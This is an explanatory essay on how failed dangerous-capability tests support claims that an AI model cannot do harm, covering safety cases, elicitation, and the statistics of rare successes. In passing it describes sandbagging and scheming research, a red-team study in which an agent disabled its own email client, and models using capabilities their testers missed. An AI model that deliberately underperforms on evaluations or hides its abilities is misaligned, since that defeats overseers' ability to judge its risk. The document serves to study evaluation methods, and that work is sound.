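# One demonstrated dangerous capability against many negative AI evaluations

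## Inability claims and the tests that support them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release. When a model fails them, the company commonly cites the failure as a reason to think the model is safe, since a model that cannot carry out an attack cannot cause the resulting harm. The weak point of this reasoning is the inference that a model cannot do something because it did not do it in a test. A model may fail for reasons other than lack of ability, and one later success can overturn a conclusion based on many failures.

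*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the company's "Critical Capability Levels", the thresholds beyond which its safety policy treats a model as a heightened risk. The tests covered weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine learning research, and deception of the model's own developers. The paper also reports that the model did worse than the human baseline on average on the machine learning tasks, but that in two cases its best attempts beat the best reference solutions written by human experts. The same tests therefore support the claim that the model falls below the threshold and contradict the claim that it can never beat an expert.

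### From a threat to a score

Evaluators cannot safely test whether a model would help build a weapon by having it help build one, so they use a proxy task, a harmless task that stands in for the dangerous one. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how to design one. Evaluators name an unacceptable outcome, list the strategies by which a user or the model itself might cause it, and design a task for each strategy. In one example, the outcome is that an AI system steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a more powerful system. One strategy is to get into the laboratory's servers over the network, and the proxy task is to find flaws in the way a system checks who is logging in, given a list of relevant information. In another example, terrorists ask a chatbot for a bioweapon cookbook, and the proxy task is to correctly answer more than half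 of a set of questions on bioweapon development.

The proxy task matches the threat loosely in both cases, but an inability claim requires only that a model that fails the task also be unable to carry out the strategy. If the task is harder than the real attack, or measures a skill the attack doesn't require, failing it is weak evidence that the model can't carry out the attack.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) breaks the same process into four steps. First, evaluators draw a graph of the capabilities that a threat requires and how they depend on each other. Second, they choose tasks that measure each capability. Third, they run the tasks and turn each result into a probability that the model can do that task. Fourth, they combine these probabilities into one figure for the dangerous capability at the top of the graph. Balesni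 and colleagues note that in practice evaluators usually draw no explicit graph and assign no explicit probabilities.

In many cyber tests, the evaluators hide a string of characters, the "flag", in a target system, and the model has to find it. Each attempt is called a run. A run is a success if the model does the task and a failure otherwise, whether the model lacked the skill, refused the request or had its tools crash partway through. A test or report that records at least one success is a positive result, and one that records none is a negative result. As in medicine, "positive" means that the thing being looked for was found. A model that succeeds in 2 out of 50 runs scores 4%, which is still a positive result.

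Scores also depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Testers can reword the prompt, give the model more computing power, or add scaffolding, which is software that lets it use tools and take many steps in a row. They can also fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the task. Clymer and colleagues regarded fine-tuning on human demonstrations as the best method available in 2024 for supporting a claim of inability. If a model still cannot do a task after this training, that is strong evidence that it lacks the ability, at least by the methods demonstrated. Some testers also use "helpful-only" versions of a model, which have not been trained to refuse, to avoid mistaking a refusal for an inability.

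### What a safety case contains

A test result becomes a reason to release a model only as part of an argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. They have since spread to aviation, the car industry and healthcare, among others. The writer of a safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe and has to convince the reader otherwise.

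In a safety case, a claim is a statement about the system, such as "this model cannot carry out a network attack". Evidence is what the developer can produce to support the claim, such as test logs, expert opinions and records of how the testers worked. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for instance because the tests resemble real networks closely enough. A defeater is a stated reason why the claim may be false or the evidence insufficient. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), who drafted a template for cyber risks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wanted developers to include defeaters in the case. The most important defeater for negative results is that the testers may not have brought out everything the model can do.

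A safety case also has a scope, the conditions under which it holds. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer leaves a buffer for one year of expected improvement in prompting and scaffolding, and has to write a new case once the buffer runs out. The sketch treats risk as unacceptable if the probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million per year or higher. No feasible number of test runs can measure a probability that small, so a developer who adopted such a limit would have to rely mostly on argument to show that the risk was below it.

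Some safety engineers, including Feakins and colleagues, object that AI developers apply the method after development and call a system safe because they could find nothing wrong with it. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that not crashing in tests is one part of a larger case. They want evidence from the earlier stages of AI development too, including what the developer did in training to limit a model's knowledge of weapons. For an inability claim, a developer who had filtered a subject out of the training data would have a reason to expect the model to fail tests on it, and the tests would then confirm that expectation. Without some such reason, the claim rests entirely on the model's failures in testing.

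### The inability argument

Developers relied on the inability argument before anyone wrote it out; two papers of 2024 gave it an explicit form. Clymer and colleagues define it as the argument that AI systems could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. They compare it to the reasons one might give for thinking that a robber will not steal a diamond, and inability corresponds to the case in which the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet. Their standard version has six premises:

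1. A red team (people who play the attacker) has identified strategies for causing the outcome with an unrestricted system.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system that fails them could not execute those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
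6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies to compete with real users and with the system itself.

Test runs give direct evidence for only one of these, the system's failure at the proxy tasks. The others are judgements about the testers, the tasks and the future, and a mistake in any of them can make the conclusion false even if the test results are correct.

Balesni and colleagues define inability in nearly the same way: the system cannot perform a set of tasks even without human attempts to prevent it. Their subject is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They split the risk into factors (the vertical bar means "given that"):

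P(scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(AI can scheme) × P(AI will scheme | AI can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | AI will scheme)

If any factor is close to zero, so is the product. An inability argument can therefore try to show either that the system cannot scheme (the factor on the left) or that a scheming system could do no serious harm (the factor on the right). Balesni and colleagues use the formula to organise the reasoning, and warn that actual numbers in it would very likely be miscalibrated.

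Either version rests on four assumptions that they regard as hard to meet. The developer must have thought of every relevant capability, tested for all of them, made the tests realistic enough to predict behaviour in use, and elicited performance near the model's ceiling. Elicitation includes making sure that the model did not deliberately underperform, or "sandbag".

Google DeepMind has published a full argument of this type for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes its two branches. The company first argues that, to cause severe harm covertly, a misaligned system would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances. It then argues from proxy tasks that the model falls short on stealth or situational awareness. The external reviewers praised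 the case for including some of its own defeaters (reasons the argument could fail), which they found unusual among public justifications for releasing a model.

The inability argument is the simplest to make, but it stops working as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expected any system able to automate half of all cognitive work to have some of the dangerous capabilities on their list. Once a model has such capabilities, its developer must argue instead that safeguards would stop the model (control), that the model would not misuse its abilities (trustworthiness), or that a credible AI adviser vouches for its safety (deference).

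According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show that a model had crossed a capability threshold, and they added safeguards as a precaution. Because company policies tend to have tiers, a company that concedes a lower level still has to make an inability claim about the higher one. OpenAI's policy, for example, requires safeguards for a model at its "High" level and a halt to further development at its "Critical" level until the safeguards meet a stricter standard.

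### One success against many failures

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write that completing a task "conclusively establishes" that a system has the capability. Successes therefore set a lower bound on what the system can do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot set an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have got the best out of a model.

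A single example is enough to show that a model can do something, because the claim requires only one way of getting the model to do it. Showing that it cannot would mean ruling out every prompt, tool, budget and form of further training that might work, and testers only ever try a few of these.

Barnett and Thiergart give an example from cybersecurity. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of memory error. Another team, Project Naptime, then put the same model into new scaffolding without retraining it. It exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The 5% result had greatly underestimated what the model could do.

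This view of failures is now widely shared. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, to which more than 100 people from companies, governments and universities contributed, describes current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability. It also treats the worst behaviour that testers find as typically only a lower bound on the worst that a model could do.

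The simple form of the claim needs qualifying for both successes and failures. A success shows that the model did that task under those conditions, but Barnett and Thiergart themselves say it is unclear how far a capability shown in one context carries over to another. A success can also show a capability "conclusively", as they put it, only if it happened as the report describes. They write that a failure to elicit a capability is not *on its own* strong evidence of its absence, so it may still be weaker evidence, or stronger evidence when something else supports it. How strong such evidence can be is disputed. Clymer and colleagues hold that capability tests can make a strong case for safety if the model falls short of danger by a wide enough margin.

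In a hypothetical case, a developer claims that its model cannot complete a certain network attack without human help during the attempt. To support the claim, it runs the model against a simulated company network 100 times. All 100 runs fail, and the developer includes this result in its safety case and releases the model. An outside group then reports that the same model completed the attack once.

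If the report is right and the group gave no help, the developer's claim is false, and another thousand failures would not change that. The developer might reply that the group used different scaffolding, which raises the question of what the original claim covered. It might also reply that somebody steered the model at a decisive moment, which would make the report inaccurate, or that an attack which works once in an unknown number of attempts is of little use to a criminal, which is a point about how dangerous a rare success is. Before the report arrived, the 100 failures were some evidence for the claim. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a model with the ability would have succeeded in the developer's own set-up, which can't be determined from the number of failures alone.

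## Which claims a single success refutes

Whether one success refutes an inability claim depends on what the claim says. The developer in the hypothetical case said that its model cannot complete the network attack without human help, and one unaided success contradicts that. If the developer had said only that the attack rarely works, or that novices gain little from the model, the same success would have been weaker evidence against the claim. Inability claims can take at least four forms.

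| Form of claim | Example | What one success does | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute claim: no one can get the model to do X | No one can get the model to complete the network attack | Refutes the claim | One success |
| Rate claim: the model does X in fewer than a stated share of attempts | The model completes the attack in fewer than 1% of attempts | Raises the estimated rate, perhaps not past 1% | More successes than chance could plausibly produce at that rate |
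| Score claim: the model scores below a threshold on a task suite | The model completes fewer than 20 of 40 hacking tasks | Adds one task to the score at most | A score at or above the threshold |
| Uplift claim: the model raises a group's success rate by no more than a stated amount | Access to the model raises novices' success rate by at most 10 percentage points | May change nothing, since the novice might have succeeded anyway | A larger difference between novices with and without the model |

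A rate claim allows for some successes, unless the claimed rate is zero, which makes it an absolute claim. If the outside group succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, its result is consistent with a claimed rate below 1%. One success in three attempts would be strong evidence against that claim, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time has only about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but the claim could still be true. The developer therefore needs to know how many attempts the group made, including any it didn't publish.

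A claim about a model's score can remain true after a striking success. Gemini 2.5 Pro had two wins over human experts, but its average was still below theirs. A success on a task outside the suite doesn't change the score, though it may give a reason to doubt that the suite measures the right thing. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) use the term "operationalisation gap" for the difference between what a benchmark measures and what people care about in use. They imagine a man who claims he can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Testing him only on Yuan vases bears on his claim if the two kinds of vase are similar enough, but not otherwise. Similarly, if a model fails a suite of hacking exercises and then breaks into a realistic network, its low score is unchanged, but the developer can no longer use that score to argue that the model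 is harmless.

An uplift claim compares two groups of people, so one person's success with the model does not refute it. If nobody in the group could succeed without help, a single success shows that the model raised the rate, though perhaps by less than the stated amount. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what users can do with it, and point out that inexperienced programmers might create malware using a model that cannot create malware itself. So an uplift claim can be false even if the model has never done the task alone. Conversely, a model that completes an attack once in 1,000 attempts may make no measurable difference to a group of novices.

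The form of claim a safety case needs depends on the harm. Harding and Sharadin accept that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, evaluators may be concerned about any situation in which the model shows the capability. The same is true of an attack that could kill thousands of people if it works once. For a fraud that pays only if it works often, a claim about the model's success rate may be enough. A safety case can also rest on the model lacking either of two abilities, so if the model succeeds at one, the case can still rest on it lacking the other.

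### One counterexample or a reproducible effect

"No one can get the model to do X" is a universal statement, like "all swans are white", which no number of white swans can prove. Its negation, "someone can get the model to do X", is an existential statement, like "unicorns exist". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Karl Popper* explains that failing to see a unicorn in one place does not establish that nobody could see one elsewhere.

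Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, built his account of science on this difference. He called the observations that a theory rules out its "potential falsifiers", and held that a theory asserts only that these are false. An absolute claim rules out every run in which the model does X, so any such run is a potential falsifier. A rate claim rules out no single run. Only a long series of runs can count against it, and someone has to decide how improbable the series must be before it does. Popper thought that rules of method, not logic alone, have to settle when to reject a probability statement.

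However, he thought scientists should treat a theory as falsified only when they discover a reproducible effect that contradicts it. "Non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science", he wrote. He also required the hypothesis describing that effect to have passed tests. For the network attack, this hypothesis might be that the model, with the outside group's scaffolding, completes the attack at least occasionally. The effect can be reproducible even if the next attempt fails. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, another team may need several hundred runs to see another success.

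Security researchers often treat one successful attack as enough to show that a system is vulnerable. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break AI agents that had email accounts, chat access and control of a computer. The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong, including one where an agent disabled its own email client in a dispute over keeping a secret. It also describes failed attempts, such as one to get an agent to help fake the sender of an email. The failed attempts don't weaken the paper's conclusion, because it claims only that the vulnerabilities exist. According to the paper, showing this often requires "only a single concrete counterexample" under realistic conditions.

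Popper's stricter standard suits laws of nature, where a result that nobody can repeat may well come from an error. An absolute claim about a model is partly a claim about events, so if the model completed the attack once, the claim is false even if the model never does it again. Reproducing the success matters mainly as evidence that the report is true. Good records can also provide some of that evidence. Shapira and colleagues published the full log of the agents' chat conversations, so readers can check much of what happened without repeating the study.

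### Blaming something other than the claim

As a young man, Popper was apprenticed to a cabinetmaker in Vienna who had spent years working on models of a perpetual motion machine. In *Unended Quest*, Popper recalls him saying, "They say you can't make it; but once it's been made they'll talk different!" The cabinetmaker was right that one working machine would refute the claim that none can be made. But a physicist who saw such a machine running would rightly look for a hidden battery before giving up the conservation of energy.

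The French physicist Duhem gave the general reason in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. A physicist always derives a prediction from many hypotheses together, including theories about how the instruments work. When the prediction fails, the physicist learns that at least one of these hypotheses is wrong, but not which one.

One of Duhem's examples is an experiment on polarised light. F. E. Neumann had assumed that the vibrations in a polarised ray are parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, a certain arrangement of light beams should produce light and dark bands. He set up the arrangement, found no bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the intensity of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that if intensity depends on average potential energy instead, Neumann's hypothesis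 is consistent with the experiment.

A reported success also depends on other assumptions. The outside group must have used the model it named, nobody must have steered the model, the simulated network must not have contained a shortcut that real networks lack, and the scoring must have been right. A developer who wants to keep its claim can dispute any of these. Someone checking the success can often inspect the logs, the target network and the scoring program separately, much as a watchmaker can take a watch apart and examine each wheel. Duhem, who made this comparison, thought the physicist was more like a doctor, who can't dissect a patient to find the illness.

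Duhem's argument also applies to failures, and it weakens them more as evidence. To infer from 100 failed runs that the model cannot complete the attack, the developer has to assume that the tools worked, that the model was trying, and that no other prompt or scaffolding would have succeeded. Nobody can confirm the last assumption from the logs, because it concerns methods that nobody has tried. Inferring capability from a success requires assumptions only about one run that has already happened. The asymmetry between successes and failures therefore comes partly from logic and partly from how many of the assumptions anyone can check.

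Inability claims about AI models also have weaker support than the case against perpetual motion, which rests on conservation of energy, a theory well tested across physics. An inability claim often has little evidence behind it except failed tests. Someone checking a reported success should still look for a trick, as a physicist would look for a hidden battery, but has less reason to be confident of finding one.

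Popper accepted that no disproof is conclusive, because a defender can always say that the results are unreliable or only seem to contradict the theory. He therefore proposed rules for defending a theory honestly. A defender may add an assumption only if it makes the theory more testable, and anyone who changes a definition must re-examine the theory as if it were new. Defenders must also accept experiments that others can check, unless counter-experiments contradict them.

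Under these rules, if the developer in the hypothetical case thinks that somebody steered the model, it can say at which step, so that others can check. If it says after the report that "cannot" meant "cannot reliably", it has replaced an absolute claim with a claim about a rate. It then has to state the rate and show that its 100 failures support that rate.

### Whether a lucky success shows an ability

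Developers usually phrase inability claims with words like "can" and "able", and philosophers disagree about whether doing something shows that one is able to do it. J. L. Austin held in his 1956 lecture *Ifs and Cans* that doing it does show this, in the ordinary English sense of the words. He thought a failure shows much less, since a golfer who misses a short putt may rightly insist that he could have holed it.

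Anthony Kenny argued in 1976 that succeeding at something is not enough to show the ability to do it. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, gives versions of two of Kenny's examples. In one, a hopeless dart player throws wildly and happens to hit the bullseye. In the other, a woman draws a card at random from a pack lying face down. She will certainly draw a red or a black card, but according to Kenny it's false that she can draw a red one and false that she can draw a black one. On this view ability requires control, and neither person controls the result.

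Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, finds some truth on both sides. After a lucky bullseye, it is hard to deny that the player was able to hit it on that throw. But Boylan also considers the moment before a throw, when a bad player who never misses the board entirely faces a board divided into a million numbered regions. The player is sure to hit at least one of them. If hitting a region always showed the ability to hit it, there would be some tiny region that this player can hit on this throw, which is an implausible claim. Boylan explains that where the dart will land isn't settled before the throw, so the claim of ability is neither true nor false at that point. Once the dart has landed, we can truly say that the player was able to hit that spot.

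Mandelkern argues that anyone who tries to do something and succeeds was able to do it on that occasion. His example is a child who hits the bullseye once in 1,000 throws. The natural answer to how likely the child is to be able to hit it at 3 pm is 0.1%, but the answer should be zero if ability requires control and the child certainly has none. He limits his claim to specific abilities, meaning abilities to do something at a particular time and place. He sees no dispute about general abilities, since doing something once obviously doesn't show that one can do it in general.

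For a safety case, this agreement matters more than the dispute. One success, however lucky, refutes a developer's claim that its model will not complete the attack for anyone, but not the weaker claim that the model has no general ability to break into networks. Some philosophers who think ability requires control set a threshold for how likely success must be. According to Mandelkern, Malte Willer suggests that being able to do something means having a good chance of succeeding if one tries. A developer who used "cannot" in this sense would be making a claim about the model's success rate without stating the rate.

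Whether a success could plausibly be luck depends on the task. A model that guesses at random will, on average, answer a quarter of four-option questions correctly. A network attack may require 20 correct steps in a row, and if a guess had a one in ten chance at each step, guessing would complete the attack about once in 10^20 attempts. The testers' surprise isn't enough to show that a success was luck, because a success can be surprising without being a fluke, as Kirley (2022) points out in writing about intentional action.

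### What it is for a model to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin apply these debates to language models. Their example of pure luck is UNIFORM, an imaginary program that ignores its input and picks each piece of text at random from its vocabulary. It has some chance of producing any text, including a working attack script, but almost no interesting claim about its abilities would be true. Harding and Sharadin therefore reject a test in which success on one question is enough. On their definition, a model is able to do X if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when its output is best explained as directed at doing X.

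The part about explanation excludes coincidences. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer will be correct, but it's no evidence that the model can add. A tester can check whether the model is adding by changing the question. If it is, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the user asks for "the sum of 23 and 34."

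Testers could treat a successful network attack in the same way. They could move the security flaw to another machine to see whether the model finds it there, and reword the instructions to see whether the attack still works. A model that had only memorised a published solution to the exercise would probably fail once the flaw had moved. Harding and Sharadin concede that the method is rough. For some very specific capabilities, any change to the input is relevant, and it's hard to say how much rewording would rule out memorisation.

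A memorised success can still do harm. A chatbot that recites a weapon recipe from its training data has given the user the recipe, even if it could not have worked one out. Harding and Sharadin allow that a model relying on memorised answers can have an ability in a particular setting, if it never meets an unfamiliar case there. An evaluator is right to exclude coincidental successes when predicting how the model will do on new tasks, but has to count them when assessing whether a dangerous output will reach a user.

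Researchers who work on training models also tend to define capability by more than one result. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a capability as a regularity across similar test conditions, "neither a benchmark label nor the outcome of a single sample". *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how models learn to reason, defines capability as the probability of success within a computing budget. It treats success as practically impossible below a threshold close to zero and as reliable above a second, higher threshold.

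One genuine success in a few dozen attempts is good evidence that a model is above the lower threshold, but little evidence of whether it reaches the higher one. An employer needs the model to reach the higher threshold for everyday work, but a criminal who can keep trying without being caught may not.

### The terms of a claim

Every claim that an AI can't do something is limited to a particular model, budget and kind of user, whether or not the developer says so. A success outside those limits refutes only a broader claim.

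It can even be hard to tell which model was tested. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model by its architecture and weights, and treat prompts, tools and text-generation settings as background conditions. They regard this division as largely a matter of convention, and suggest that anything evaluators hold fixed in every test may count as part of the model. They also think very complex scaffolding can amount to a new model.

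If the weights define the model, fine-tuning produces a different one. A developer whose claim covers only the exact model that users get could then validly answer a success after fine-tuning by saying that the outside group tested a different model. That reply doesn't work for an inability argument of the kind that Clymer and colleagues describe, which requires the model to fail even after fine-tuning.

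Updates raise a similar problem, because a company may change a model and keep its name. A success with last month's version does not strictly contradict a claim about this month's, but the developer would need some reason to think the update had removed the ability. A lower score does not always provide one. Harding and Sharadin mention a coding test on which GPT-4 seemed to get worse between updates, when only the formatting of its code had changed.

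Budget and tools also matter. Barnett and Thiergart cite results in which new scaffolding, and then extra attempts, raised GPT-4 Turbo's score at exploiting memory errors. The higher scores refute the claim that the model could not exploit these errors, but not the claim that it exploited few of them with the original set-up.

As for users, Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators can probably get more out of a model than amateurs can, but perhaps not more than a state, which has more resources and keeps its abilities classified. A success by a state's hackers would therefore not refute a claim about amateurs. How safe the public is if such a claim is true depends on security, because if the weights leak, attackers can work with the model on nearly the same terms as the evaluators. If the worry is that a model might act on its own, there is no human user to specify. Barnett and Thiergart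 warn that a misaligned system might then use capabilities that its testers missed.

A developer could write all of these terms into its claim. It might say that version 2 of the model, used through the company's website, will not complete the network attack for someone without security training who makes up to 100 attempts. If a team of professionals then succeeds with its own scaffolding after 5,000 attempts, that result does not refute the developer's claim, but it does refute the broader claim that nobody can get the model to complete the attack. Whether the release was justified depends on which claim the safety case needed. If professional criminals could use the model in the same way as the team did, the safety case needed the broader one.

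In the hypothetical case, the developer said that the model cannot complete the attack without human help during the attempt. It named no scaffolding, budget or kind of user, so a success with different scaffolding refutes the claim. The developer can still make a narrower claim, but it would then have to show that the people it is worried about could not obtain or build similar scaffolding.

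## How much a run of failures shows

The developer in the hypothetical case bases its claim that the model cannot complete the network attack on 100 failed runs. A model that could never complete the attack would fail all 100, but so might one that succeeds once in 200 attempts. If the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances of the next, we can calculate how rare the successes would have to be.

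### The highest rate that fits the failures

If a model completes the attack in a share p of its runs, n independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. A model with a 1% success rate would fail 100 times in a row 37% of the time, so the developer's 100 failures give little reason to reject that rate. A model with a 5% success rate would fail that many times in a row only 0.6% of the time, which is a good reason to reject 5%.

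Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate for which the record would have had a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 failures, the limit is 2.95%. If the true success rate were higher, the developer would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

The limit is roughly 3/n, which can be worked out without a calculator. This is because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical article, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to use it. They applied it to published reports on keyhole removals of the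 appendix and gall bladder, none of which recorded an injury to a major blood vessel that cost a patient a limb or their life. The risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 operations for the largest series of patients, and 12 in 100 for the smallest. The rule works even for small samples. For 20 patients it gives 15%, and the exact formula gives 14%.

Each tenfold reduction in the upper limit on the success rate takes about ten times as many runs. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, 29 failures without a success put the limit below 10%, 299 put it below 1%, and 2,995 put it below 0.1%.

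The 95% describes the method, not the probability that this model's rate is below 2.95%. If many developers calculated their limits this way, at most one in twenty would get a limit below the true rate. To get that probability for a single model, the developer needs a prior, a judgement of how likely each rate was before the test. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that a Bayesian calculation agrees with the rule of three if the prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

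That prior is a poor choice for a network attack because it gives no weight to the developer's claim that the rate is exactly zero. After 100 failures, it implies a 99% probability of at least one success in the next 10,000 runs. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that priors and limits chosen out of caution can backfire when someone uses them for further predictions. They recommend building existing knowledge into the prior, because it is "better to be candid than conservative".

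Another 100 runs could contain more than three successes without contradicting the rule of three. A model with a success rate of 2.95% would average about three per 100 runs, and would produce four or more about a third of the time. Tuyl and colleagues suggest four as a better limit on the number of successes in a second experiment of the same size.

### One success in 100 runs

Suppose that the outside group decided in advance to make 100 runs, and that one of them succeeded. The usual exact limits for this case are named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, who published them in 1934. The upper limit is the rate at which one success or none would have had a 5% chance:

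(1 − p)^100 + 100p(1 − p)^99 = 0.05

This gives about 4.7%. The lower limit is the rate at which one success or more would have had a 5% chance, so that 1 − (1 − p)^100 = 0.05, which gives about 0.05%. (Each limit has 95% confidence on its own side. The range between them therefore has 90% confidence.)

| Record | Lower limit | Upper limit | Chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
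| 0 successes in 100 runs | 0 | 2.95% | Anywhere from 0 to almost 100% |
| 1 success in 100 runs | 0.05% | 4.7% | At least 99% |

The upper limit rises by less than two percentage points, and the lower limit by only 0.05. But the change in the lower limit matters more for an attack that needs to work only once. At the new lower limit, 10,000 attempts would produce about five successes on average, with a probability of about 99% of at least one. Before the observed success, the developer could still maintain that 10,000 attempts would produce none.

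The developer might ask to count its own 100 failures too. That would be fair if both groups used the same set-up, and the record would then be one success in 200. The lower limit would fall to 0.026%, and at that rate 10,000 attempts would still have a 92% chance of producing a success. The formulas are valid only if nobody chose the number of runs after seeing the results, so the calculation would be unreliable if a group ran the model until something worked and then reported only its last 100 runs.

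### Many attempts in deployment

Whether 10,000 attempts is realistic depends on the attack. A thousand people making ten attempts each would reach it. For questions typed into a chatbot, 10,000 is tiny. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day.

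The mismatch leaves a wide band of success rates that testers will probably miss and users will probably find.

| True success rate | Chance that 100 test runs all fail | Chance that 1,000 test runs all fail | Chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Practically zero | Practically 100% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 100% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Over 99.9% |
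| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 10% |

If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 0.1% of runs, a developer who makes 100 runs has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes, but 10,000 runs will almost certainly include at least one.

These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, but in practice some prompts work much better than others. If the attempts have success probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and a few unusually effective prompts may account for most of it. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 works half the time and the rest never work. The average success rate is 0.05%, and a tester who tries 100 prompts at random will see no success 95% of the time. An attacker who finds a working prompt can then succeed half the time by reusing it.

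Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, try to learn more from a set of failures than how many there were. For each test query, they measure an "elicitation probability", the probability that the model's answer would show the harmful behaviour. Two queries that each produce a refusal on one attempt may have probabilities of 0.1% and one in a billion, but a count of failures treats them the same. The researchers take the ten highest probabilities in the test set, fit a line to how quickly such extremes grow with the number of queries, and extend it to estimate the extremes for a larger number of queries.

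They tried this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries per substance. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the risk from the most dangerous query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped curve.

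This is much better than having only a count of zero, but it requires test queries drawn from the same distribution as the real ones. The researchers also modelled attackers who don't learn from their failures, and they relied mostly on behaviours whose probability they could calculate directly from the model, such as producing a specific sentence containing the instructions. A network attack can take many steps and succeed in many different ways, so its probability is much harder to calculate without running the attack.

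### Comparing a higher rate with a lower one

A confidence limit shows which rates fit a record, but not how far the record should change anyone's mind. The likelihood ratio measures that for two specific hypotheses. It is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to tests in which evaluators send a model prompts and count harmful outputs. Each harmful output corresponds to a success in the network example. Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec's research lab, compares a model with an elevated harm rate p to one with a lower rate rp. She usually sets r to one half, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. If none of n prompts produces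 a harmful output, the likelihood ratio is:

[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A negative result on all 520 is 0.77 times as likely at a harmful-output rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%. Someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely would now put the probability of the higher one at 44%. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate would fall from 50% to 7%. At a rate of 1%, the 520 prompts would produce about five harmful outputs on average, so getting none is surprising and quite informative. The same result is nearly worthless for distinguishing the two lower rates, since even a rate of 0.1% would produce only about one harmful output every two tests.

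Reading the formula the other way gives the number of failures needed for a given strength of evidence, again with a lower rate of half the higher one:

| Aim | Higher rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

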